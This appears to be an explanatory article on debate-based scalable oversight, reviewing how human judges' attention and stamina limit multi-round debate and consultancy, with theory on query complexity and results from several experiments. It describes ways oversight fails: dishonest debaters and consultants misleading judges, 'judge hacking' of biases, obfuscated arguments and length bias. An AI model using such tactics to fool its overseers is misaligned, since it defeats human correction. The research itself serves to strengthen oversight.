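# How Long Can a Human Judge Keep Questioning? Attention and Stamina Limits in Multi-Round AI Oversight

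## What a human judge does in interactive oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot do, or cannot check, without help. Several proposed solutions use a person as a judge. One or two AI systems argue for an answer, and the person follows the exchange, asks questions, and then decides which answer is right. Researchers at OpenAI described the best-known version, debate, in 2018, and others have since tested variants with human judges.

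The need for such help comes from how developers train AI assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a system's outputs, and developers train the system to produce outputs that people would score highly. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. Someone who does not understand the science can hardly give feedback that makes the report more correct. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training will reward answers that merely sound true. A capable system may also learn to exploit its judges' existing beliefs and biases. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but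 Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) discusses this failure as judge hacking.

### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts by ordering tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise success at others they cannot do themselves, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find, so a second AI system has to point it out. The person may then be unable to tell whether the alleged flaw is real, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to respond to that reply. In a debate, this exchange continues until the person judging it has enough information to decide.

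Debate is a game in which two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the other system loses. The judge's instruction can be as simple as picking whichever system "said the most useful true thing". The method depends on lying being harder in this game than refuting a lie, a claim the three researchers leave to experiment.

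"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Bob's first statement would have chosen Bali without remembering the passport, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. So the debate ends when one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, which may be well after the judge first feels sure. It can still be short, because the debaters follow a single line of argument instead of going through beaches, temperatures and every other consideration. Either debater could have steered towards a better line, so the one they follow is evidence about the ones they didn't.

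A round is one full cycle in which each expert speaks once and the judge may respond. A session is all the rounds on one question, ending in one decision. Authors count rounds differently, so debate lengths should be compared with care. For example, Irving and colleagues describe "Alaska" followed by "Bali" as two rounds, which is one round under the definition used here. "Debate" can also refer to methods in which several AI models discuss a problem among themselves and vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge, which is the kind relevant to human stamina.

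In the original debate proposal, both debaters choose their answers and may even agree. Experimenters usually assign one expert the correct answer and the other a wrong one, because they want to know whether the judge finds the truth. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who may be defending a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with the consultant on the wrong side half the time. The judge in a consultancy has to think of every awkward question alone, because there is no opposing expert with a motive to expose a misleading quotation.

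Either protocol can be static, where the judge reads a finished transcript and decides, or interactive, where the judge asks questions during the exchange. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In their static consultancies, an AI model asked the questions and the human judge saw only the resulting transcript.

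### One session from start to finish

To score a judge, an experimenter needs questions with known answers that the judge cannot answer unaided. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Only the debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read the story. Each speech could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of word-for-word quotations, which were highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. On every turn, the judge gave a credence, the probability they assigned to an answer at that moment.

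In one session, the judge had to decide why the Russian agent Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans in "The Cool War", a spy farce. The right answer was that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The judge knew nothing yet, so began at 50% for each answer.

Both debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. The honest debater quoted a report about a cache of small arms and the arrest of two Cuban agents, who complained that a "fat little Russian" had framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge's credence in the right answer fell to 30%, partly because the judge mistakenly thought the honest debater had not mentioned arms. The judge asked the honest debater whether the fat little Russian was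 Pashkov, and asked the dishonest debater for the whole passage around its quotation.

In the second round, the honest debater pointed to the words the judge had missed and quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat. The dishonest debater fell back on Cold War history. The judge admitted the slip ("not sure where I was mentally last week"), moved to 60% and asked how Pashkov had framed anyone. In the third round, the honest debater presented the scene in which Pashkov leaves an invoice stolen from the Cubans on the seat of a stolen car. The dishonest debater finally quoted part of the requested passage, in which the invoice goes into Pashkov's pocket. The judge ended the debate at 99% for the right answer.

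A judge who decided after one round would have been wrong with 70% confidence. The lapse of attention did no lasting harm because an opponent had a reason to point it out and another round to do it in.

In a consultancy session on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer for eleven rounds. The judge asked for quotations, summaries, the opening of the story and its ending, stayed around 50% for most of the session, and settled on the wrong answer at 60%. The consultant had typed out the line about the invoice and the pocket as early as the third speech, but nobody connected it to the stolen car. Michael and colleagues picked these two transcripts as illustrations, so they show what a long session can be like for a judge but not how often either outcome occurs.

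By comparing credences with outcomes over many sessions, an experimenter can measure a judge's calibration, which is how closely stated credences match the share of answers that prove right. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated judge gives 70%, about seven in ten are correct. Michael and colleagues sort credences into bins ten percentage points wide and calculate the gap between each bin's stated confidence and its actual success rate. Calibration matters here because a judge who loses track of the argument does little damage by ending at 55%, but at 95% may have confidently approved a false answer. Irving and colleagues suggested at the outset that credences taken during a session can also show when a debate is not converging. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side near the end, the verdict is worth little.

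### What the proposal assumes about people

The judge in a debate does not need to be able to find the answer. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to one small inference that the judge can check, even if some of the words in it are unfamiliar. The judge must check that last step reliably, be willing to drop a prior belief when the argument goes against it, and count one exposed flaw against a debater even when that debater has made a more moving point elsewhere. Irving and colleagues doubt that people do the last of these naturally, and they leave open whether people are good enough judges overall.

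In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) asked psychologists and other social scientists to help study how people judge debates. AI systems of the time could not yet debate in ordinary language, so they proposed using human debaters in order to start studying the judge immediately. They also worried that debate might improve the answers of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen the answers of judges below it, because debaters would learn to exploit the weaker judges' flaws. They call this only an intuition. If it is right, length and fatigue matter more than a small loss of accuracy would suggest, since the same person might be above the threshold in the first hour and below it in the sixth.

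Their own informal trials showed that a judge can easily err for reasons unrelated to ability. In the first, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge hardly spoke, misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater. The honest debater couldn't see what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In the second trial, they let the judge ask questions throughout.

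Irving and colleagues expected human time to be too expensive for people to judge every debate, so they proposed training a model to predict the human verdict and having it judge most of them. Each human decision then influences many of the model's verdicts. A judge's random lapses will partly average out in the training data, but a model can learn lapses that occur every time a session runs long.

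### Rounds, hours and order

Three separate limits bear on such a judge, and a bad decision can come from any of them.

The judge's workload depends partly on the number of rounds in a session, because each round adds text that the judge has to connect with what came before. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can take in only three at a time. In theory the verdict can still be sound if each step can be checked in isolation, but they suspect that real people working this way would make more mistakes. Experiments have mostly been much shorter. Khan and colleagues limited the whole transcript to 900 words over three rounds. Carro and colleagues also used three rounds, and limited each speech to 100 words to keep their judges' attention.

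Accuracy can fall as rounds are added even if nobody is tired. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that weaker AI judges, which do not tire, lost accuracy after the second round of debate. They suggest that the debater on the wrong side grows more persuasive as the rounds go on. The same could happen with a human judge. A liar caught out by a quotation in round two may have built a whole story around it by round four, and each new claim draws attention away from the one that had settled the matter. Debaters can also use extra turns for showmanship. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an added rebuttal turn helped a weak AI judge, but the debater who got that turn increasingly filled it with bold type, capital letters and accusations. An added round let the honest debater correct the judge in "The Cool War", but in another session it would have given a dishonest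 debater time to recover.

The total time a person spends judging in a day is a separate quantity that builds up across sessions. Irving and Askell capped one of their transcripts at 3,000 words and wanted judges to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes on it. At that pace, an eight-hour day without breaks would hold 24 to 32 sessions and as many as 96,000 words. Psychologists have long studied the vigilance decrement, in which people miss more the longer they spend on a watching task. The number of rounds is a poor measure of this kind of load. The three rounds about Pashkov were spread over about a week because participants took their turns when they logged in, while another judge might do thirty one-round sessions back to back. Breaks may help a tired judge, though they don't shorten a transcript, and cutting rounds gives the judge no rest if more sessions fill the time saved.

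The order in which the judge hears the arguments can distort a decision even in one short round with an alert judge. Irving and colleagues foresaw an advantage for either the first or the second speaker. They offered several remedies, including having both sides speak at once and debating the same question twice with the speakers swapped. Holding two debates gives the judge twice as much to absorb, however, which makes the other two problems worse. Michael and colleagues later made only the opening statements simultaneous, for fear that the first speaker would frame the question, and then had the debaters alternate because that was easier for the judge to follow. Carro and colleagues kept every round simultaneous, citing earlier evidence that judges lean towards the second speaker.

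In practice, long sessions, tiredness and the pull of the most recent speech tend to occur together. Suppose a judge gets the last session of the afternoon wrong, in its sixth round, just after the dishonest side has spoken. If the session was too long, the remedy is fewer rounds. If the judge was too tired, it is an earlier slot, and if the final speech was too fresh in mind, it is a different speaking order. To find out which cause applies, an experimenter has to change one of the three while holding the other two constant.

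## Estimating how little the judge needs to read

A judge who follows every speech may tire or lose track of the argument, so it helps to know how much of a debate the judge must read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study this mathematically in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read to decide a debate correctly. The verifier is a simple program that stands in for the human judge. It can read bits of both the question and the transcript, choosing each one based on what it has already read. It decides correctly if the debater on the right side can win whatever the other debater does.

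### The cross-examination protocol

Suppose two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about a yes-or-no question that a long calculation would settle. The calculation takes the form of a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice says the final gate gives 0, meaning "no", and Bob says it gives 1. Everyone knows how the circuit is wired, but the judge has no time to run it.

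Alice first writes down the value of every gate. Bob then points to one gate whose value he says doesn't follow from its inputs. The verifier reads Bob's pointer, the value Alice wrote for that gate and the values of its two inputs, and checks that single gate. Bob wins if Alice got it wrong, or if he points to the final gate and Alice wrote 1 there, because she has then conceded. Otherwise Alice wins.

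Alice can't hide a false answer. If the true answer is "yes" and every gate follows from its inputs, the final gate is 1. To make it 0, she must falsify at least one gate, which Bob can find by working forward from the inputs. If the true answer is "no", she writes the true values and Bob has no error to point to.

In a circuit of 2^20 gates (about a million), Bob needs 20 bits to point to one gate, because each bit halves the number of gates he could mean. The gate's value takes one more bit and its two inputs take one each, so the verifier reads 23 bits in all. The general bound is log2(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit, so a circuit of a trillion gates needs about 43.

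If each speech counts once, the exchange takes one round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a game in which the debaters take turns choosing which input to follow down the circuit until they reach a bit of the original question. If the circuit is 20 gates deep, this game takes ten rounds, with each debater giving one bit per round, and the verifier reads at most 21 bits. So the number of rounds is a poor guide to how much the verifier has to read.

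No protocol can do much better. A verifier that reads three bits, choosing each based on those it has already read, has at most seven positions it could look at. With 20 bits, it has about a million. If the answer can depend on any one of n input bits, the verifier must be able to reach all of them, so it needs to read at least log2(n) bits. Letting the verifier use randomness and be wrong up to a third of the time saves at most about three bits.

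The main theorem extends this to PSPACE/poly, the class of problems a computer can solve with unlimited time, memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, and a crib sheet that depends only on that length. For exactly these problems, the number of bits the verifier needs to read grows in proportion to log n. The proof applies cross-examination to the verifier. The debaters hold an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the calculation the verifier would have used to judge it, and Bob points to one step of the calculation.

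*Debate is efficient with your time* estimates that the judge needs around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum. If judging a debate about an n-bit input takes a circuit of n² gates, the bound for a million bits is about 43 queries, which is still very few.

### What the count leaves out

Debate Query Complexity does not count the length of the transcript. In the example above, Alice writes about a million bits so that the verifier can read 23. A person checking one gate per second, day and night, would need 12 days to check them all. The judge relies on Bob to do this carefully instead. If he misses the bad gate, Alice wins, and the 23 bits do not reveal the mistake.

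Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume all-powerful debaters, so their Bob never misses anything, but real debaters have limits. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) discusses the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into sub-questions so hard that the opponent can't find the flaw, even when both know there is one. Writing out every step avoids this but takes much more work. For a large change to a piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part of the code works. In a debate that focuses on one disputed point, the question might instead become which version of a library is running in production, which a person can quickly check.

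The verifier also makes no mistakes. Checking an AND gate is trivial, but the last step of a real debate usually calls for human judgment. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents an earlier form of the protocol that counts those judgments directly. Its example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice carries out the review, predicting at each step what a human would say, and Bob stops her where he thinks she has gone wrong. People judge only the disputed step, such as whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw.

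One judgment would be enough, however long the review, if people always gave the same answer to that question. They don't, so Alice states the share of people who would see a flaw, say three quarters, and the verifier polls human raters to check whether she is close. The number of ratings depends on how much small shifts in human opinion can change the final result, and doesn't otherwise grow with the length of the task. If a shift in opinion can move the result by no more than its own size, the published formula gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because the verifier has to reject an estimate that is off by a sixth of a percentage point. These constants come from a proof, and a practical version would surely use a coarser test.

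People do disagree this much about single steps. The research organisation Ought (2020) split arguments about film reviews into small steps and showed each judge only one. The two-level arguments had about four steps each, and an argument passed only if every step did. Judges gave widely varying credences to the same step, and the average was above 50% for most steps, even when the claim was false. Accuracy on 49 arguments ranged from 55% to 69%, depending on how Ought combined the answers, compared with about 50% for guessing.

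In one case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The evidence showed that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading, but not that the politics was the reason, and the judges missed this gap. The rebutting side could only quote from the review, so it had no way to point out what the evidence lacked. Cross-examination would have let an opponent pick out the weak step, but the judges already had that step in front of them.

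### One judgment or twenty

Of the 23 bits in the example, 20 are an address, which a person could follow like a page reference or leave to software. Only the check at the end takes judgment. A judge who has to settle a separate point in each round, with the verdict depending on all of them, is in a much worse position.

Suppose a judge has a 2% chance of making a mistake on each judgment, independent of the others. If a debate comes down to one decisive check, the judge has a 2% chance of getting it wrong. If the debate requires twenty successive judgments to all be correct, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. To bring that back down to 2%, the judge would have to make a mistake only about once in a thousand judgments.

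In practice, slips are unlikely to be independent, because a judge who misunderstands a key term may get five answers wrong for the same reason. If all the slips occurred together, the chance of having any would fall back to 2%, and it could not exceed 40% however the slips were related. A slip also doesn't have to ruin the verdict if someone corrects it in time, as the honest debater did in the debate about Pashkov.

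More checks can also protect the judge. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who questions a single AI system and rejects its claim at the first failed check. Each added check makes a false claim less likely to survive, but also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. The chance that a true claim is accepted is at least the product of the reliabilities of all the rounds, the same calculation as above.

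This gives a review both a minimum and a maximum length. In one example, a correctly done check lets a false claim through 20% of the time. The person does the first check correctly 98.5% of the time, and that rate falls by 0.1 percentage points each round. To accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones, the review must have between 2 and 11 rounds. The figures for human reliability are made up for illustration, as nobody has measured them for this kind of review.

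Several easy checks can be more reliable than one hard check, even though they give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two matrices by hand with running five quick randomised tests of the result, given the same total effort. With the reliabilities they assume, the full multiplication could accept a wrong result up to 6.2% of the time, and the five tests up to 3.3%. The advantage depends on how hard the full multiplication is. When they halve its assumed mental load, its error rate falls to at most 3.4%, so both methods meet their 5% target.

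Their scheduling example shows how much work a good opponent saves. An organiser checks a conference timetable against 100 requirements, picking requirements at random and carrying out each check correctly 90% of the time. The organiser needs more than 300 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad timetable to 5%. If Bob is capable enough to point to the broken requirement, one check is enough.

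When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, one wrong verdict can lead the model to make several mistakes. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study AI debaters that learn the right answers only from a judge's verdicts. They construct problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes in total with a perfect judge, but on the order of d times k mistakes if the judge gets k verdicts wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels except for k corrupted ones, the corruption adds little more than k mistakes in the long run. The d times k result is a worst case, but it means that a low error rate among judges doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the model they train.

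### How many judgments a sensitive argument needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that Bob can find the flaw in Alice's argument. He needs to know only how its parts fit together. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob picks one at random, Alice splits that one in turn, and so on, until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge. The human makes one judgment per run, and Alice loses if it goes against her.

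Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. If she lists 66 such papers but fewer than 50 really qualify, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If she lists only 50, a single false claim is enough to overturn the majority, and his chance may be as low as one in 50.

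Li and colleagues measure this fragility with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under that rule. With 66 claimed papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. With 50, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. For an argument that fails if any one of its 99 steps is false, ρ is 99. Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, so if errors have changed the conclusion, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one. Alice loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit, so she has to find an argument whose conclusion still holds if a few sub-claims are false.

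These chances multiply across levels of sub-claims, so with d levels, a run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table shows the results when ρ is 4 and every claim has 99 sub-claims.

| Levels | Minimum chance of catching a false claim in one run | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Final claims in the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 47 | 9,801 |
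| 3 | 1 in 64 | 191 | 970,299 |

This is far less than checking everything, but the judge still has to make many judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn what a human would say is to ask. With three levels, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 queries. That minimum includes Bob's queries as well as the judge's, so Bob could do much of the work if he can predict human answers well. The 2023 protocol needs only one query from the judge, but the debaters have to work through the whole tree. A computer could handle the million claims in a three-level tree, but a ten-level tree would have about 10^20.

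Arguments also need to be sturdy in oversight without debate. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design protocols with a single AI system and no opponent. The judge can rely on spot checks if a small share of wrong human answers wouldn't change the result. If the result depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making results sturdier by rephrasing questions or taking the majority view of several people.

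The sensitive-debate protocol still treats the final human judgment as correct, an assumption that matters more as levels are added. With three levels and a judge who is wrong 2% of the time in either direction, an honest Alice loses 2% of her runs to the judge's mistakes, so she is almost certain to lose at least one of 191 runs. A dishonest Alice may lose only 3.5%, so telling the two apart with 95% reliability would take well over a thousand judgments. With one level, a dishonest Alice loses at least 26% of her runs, and 17 judgments are enough.

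## Choosing the number of rounds: what debate experiments show

Theory gives a minimum for how much a judge must read, but only experiments with people can show how many rounds a judge needs to reach the right verdict. So far, experimenters have mostly picked a number of rounds, usually three, and measured accuracy at that length.

### From one round to three

The first tests used the fewest rounds. *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) had each debater make one argument for an assigned answer. A follow-up, *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, gave each side one chance to rebut the other. Neither format significantly improved judges' accuracy.

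A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debate did help on questions from the same collection, but they had changed much more than the length of the debates. Judges in the 2022 experiments could skim the story for 90 seconds, and may have learned more from that than from the debaters. Michael and colleagues' judges never saw the story, but they had unlimited time with the arguments and could ask questions. We therefore can't tell how much a third round helps by comparing the two sets of results.

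One of the changes does bear directly on length. In a debate with a fixed last round, nobody can answer the final speeches. When both sides speak at once, these make up half of all speeches in a two-round debate, a third in a three-round debate and a tenth in a ten-round one. In the 2023 experiment, the judge decided after each round whether to continue, so a debater could never count on a false claim going unanswered. Michael and colleagues suspect that this made the arguments more reliable. If they are right, the possibility of another round can help the judge even if that round never happens.

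The study ran 413 sessions with 19 people. In 154 sessions two people debated, in 96 a person acted as consultant, and in the rest GPT-4 played the experts. Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The highest achievable accuracy was probably about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous even to people who had read the story. Accuracy also varied a lot between judges. The best two got all 36 of their human debates right, so the choice of judge may matter as much as the protocol.

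The human debates averaged about a third fewer rounds than the consultancies (2.7 against 4.0), but their judges had only about a tenth less to read, because two debaters together wrote about 1,320 characters per round and a consultant wrote about 1,000. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy.

Michael and colleagues also estimated how much the judge learned per round. They compared the judge's final credence in the right answer with the starting credence and expressed the ratio in bits, so that going from 50% to 100% counts as one bit. Human debates yielded 0.09 bits per round and human consultancies 0.01. These figures look small beside an accuracy of 84% because the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who starts at 50% can gain at most one bit, but loses 3.3 bits by ending with 5% on the right answer.

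A fourth round would not necessarily have added another 0.09 bits. Judges stopped when they thought they had heard enough, so long debates probably had hard questions or evasive experts. Suppose an easy debate ends after two rounds with the judge at 95%, while a hard one lasts five rounds and ends at 60%. Long debates would look less accurate than short ones, even if every round helped. There were also few long debates to learn from. The standard deviation was 1.1 rounds, so a debate of five rounds was already unusual.

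The value of a round also depends on who is debating. When GPT-4 played both debaters, judges let the sessions run for 3.8 rounds on average and learned almost nothing per round (0.00 bits, after rounding). One reason is that GPT-4 kept quoting the same passages, which gave judges little new information. About 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. Models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, may use their turns better.

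In this kind of experiment, an extra round also gives the judge more evidence. The two debaters could together quote up to 500 characters per round, or 1.8% of an average story, so if they always quoted the maximum, the judge would have seen the entire text after about 55 rounds. On other tasks, such as checking a proof that the judge can already see, another round adds argument but may add no evidence. A number of rounds that works for stories the judge can't read may therefore be wrong for proofs or code.

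### Three rounds on three kinds of question

Khan and colleagues used three rounds in all their experiments with human judges. They considered three the minimum for a real exchange, with an opening statement, a critique of the other side and a defence. Three fixed rounds also gave judges two chances to ask questions and kept them from ending the session too soon. The debaters were AI models told to write about 100 words per speech, and software filtered out speeches under 70 words or over 150. In the final test, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts and were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate test with no arguments to read, judges were right 60% of the time.

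Those judges had no prior opinions about the stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) kept the three rounds but chose a subject on which people do have opinions. The study recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over claims such as whether homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking bacteria and viruses. Each judge gave a verdict before and after the session. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

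In 140 of the consultancies, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. After three rounds, the judge still had the right answer in only 49.3% of these cases, so consultants could mislead judges without hours of argument.

The most recent of these experiments, by Carro and colleagues, used three short rounds and asked about technologies unfamiliar to most people, such as quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. Among 92 people who each judged one debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Nineteen judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among 80 people who judged a consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

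The improvement within the debate group is fairly convincing, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower and had more room to improve. In final accuracy, debate leads by about nine points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 15 points. The earlier experiments give better evidence that debate beats consultancy.

| Experiment | Rounds | Sessions | Accuracy before or without the arguments | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
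|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | Judge's choice (average 2.7 in debate, 4.0 in consultancy) | 154 debates, 96 consultancies | About 50% (chance) | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, final test | 3 | 953 in total | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 3 | 448 debates, 448 consultancies | 63% (debate), 61% (consultancy) | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, single judges | 3 | 92 debates, 80 consultancies | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 58% | 49% |

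The three experiments with exactly three rounds ended at 88%, 70% and 58% accuracy in debate, so something other than the number of rounds accounts for most of the difference. The most likely explanation is whether judges could verify the evidence. Khan and colleagues' software checked every quotation against the story and marked whether it was genuine, and 81% of the judges they surveyed said they relied mostly on quotations. Carro and colleagues' judges had no such check. If accuracy is poor after three rounds, giving the judge a way to verify what the debaters cite may help more than adding a fourth round.

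None of these four experiments compared different numbers of rounds for human judges. Three fixed the number, and in the fourth the judge chose it. The experiments show that people can benefit from about three rounds of debate, but not whether two would have worked as well or five would have worked better.

A judge's growing confidence also doesn't show how many rounds are enough. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, where judges heard from a single expert over three rounds, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, but accuracy did not improve.

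### How many errors come from inattention

If judges often miss things even in short sessions, adding text could make them miss more. Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of each wrong verdict in their human debates and consultancies, sometimes giving several for one session. In 38% of the failed debates, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. Khan and colleagues did the same for their final test and found that the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence in 25% of the failed debates.

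These are shares of the errors, and most debates ended correctly. Judges got 16% of the debates wrong in the first experiment and 12% in the second, so inattention played a part in about 6% of all debates in the first (roughly nine sessions) and 3% in the second (roughly 15). Perfect attention would have raised accuracy by at most six and three percentage points, respectively, and probably less, since some of those sessions had other problems too.

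Inattention accounts for a smaller share of the errors in consultancies (20% and 11%) than in debates, because consultancies have more errors of other kinds, especially the judge's failure to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. As a share of all sessions, errors from inattention come to about 5% and 2% in consultancy, close to the figures for debate. Following two opposing experts doesn't seem to have strained judges' attention much more than questioning one.

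More often, the honest debater was at fault. Poor use of evidence contributed to 46% of the failed debates in Michael and colleagues' experiment and 67% in Khan and colleagues'. Longer debates could help, because another round gives an honest debater a second chance to produce the decisive quotation. But Khan and colleagues noticed that their AI debaters often repeated earlier quotations in later rounds.

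The low rates of inattention may not carry over to ordinary working conditions. The researchers screened out many careless judges, so an organisation that uses whoever is on shift should expect more lapses. Khan and colleagues started with 30 people and kept 21, dropping those who often disagreed with the others or wrote poor explanations. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people across all their experiments and kept 507 responses. They removed some responses to balance the groups and others because the person failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast.

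The labels also don't record when a lapse happened. A judge who misreads the opening statement because a phone rings gets the same label as one who has lost track of the argument by round three. A count of inattention errors is therefore a poor measure of fatigue, even though tired judges presumably make more of them.

### Why sessions this short can't reveal fatigue

Adults typically read about 240 words a minute. Debates in Khan and colleagues' experiments usually had six speeches of 100 words, which take two and a half minutes to read. That was the maximum length in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000 words, or just over four minutes of reading.

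Judging takes longer than reading, since the judge also has to think, write questions and explain the verdict. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a session took about 11 minutes. Khan and colleagues report over a thousand hours of judging for 6,476 judgments, or a little over nine minutes each. Some of that time was spent waiting, because in interactive sessions their system usually took 30 to 60 seconds to produce the next round, about as long as the judge would then need to read it.

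A person who can follow an argument for ten minutes may not manage it for an hour, and none of these experiments could detect the difference. Hardly any session involved 40 minutes of continuous questioning, so even a collapse in accuracy at that point would not have shown up in the results. Some of Michael and colleagues' sessions stretched over days, but the judge took each turn separately.

Fatigue might still build up from one session to the next. Khan and colleagues gave each judge 47 questions in the final test, about seven hours of work, but spread it over four weeks. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a judge who did the average number of debates and consultancies would have spent nearly three hours on them. Carro and colleagues ruled out any build-up by giving each person a single debate. All the accuracy figures above combine early and late sessions, so we can't tell from them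 whether a judge's fifth verdict in a sitting is worse than the first. Khan and colleagues shuffled the questions for each judge, so harder questions shouldn't cluster at the end, and an analyst who had the time of each verdict could look for a decline in their data.

At 200 words per round, going from three rounds to six adds only two and a half minutes of reading. Filling an hour with reading alone would take 72 rounds. If human judges did worse with six short rounds than with three in a single session, tiredness would be an unlikely explanation. It would make more sense to examine what the debaters said in the extra rounds and how much the judge had to remember.

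### Longer speeches instead of more rounds

A designer can also give the judge more material by lengthening the speeches. Khan and colleagues tested this with human judges in November 2023, in one of the smaller experiments before their final test. Debaters wrote 80 to 110 words per speech in one condition and 300 to 350 in the other. The researchers varied which questions each judge saw at which length, so differences between judges or questions should not explain a difference in results. A whole debate totaled 480 to 660 words in the short condition, about two and a half minutes of reading, and 1,800 to 2,100 words in the long one, about eight minutes.

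Tripling the length seems to have made no large difference. Across all the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, with various word limits, judges were right in 86% to 92% of static debates. But a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment produced 578 verdicts on 32 questions. If these were split evenly between debate and consultancy and between short and long, each of the four groups had about 145 verdicts, and a seven-point gap between short and long debates could be due to chance.

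The judges didn't feel overloaded. Shortly before this experiment, 16 of the 21 answered a survey. Nine said longer arguments were easier to judge, and six said length made no difference. Seven (44%) thought more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually made up their minds after the first round. These answers are a reason to test longer debates, but a judge may find an argument easier to follow without judging it more accurately.

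Longer speeches can also win simply because they are longer. When Khan and colleagues had AI debaters aim for 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo as the judge tended to favour the longer versions. They concluded that AI judges prefer long arguments even when their quality is lower. People may or may not share this bias, but setting the same length limit for both debaters removes most of the risk.

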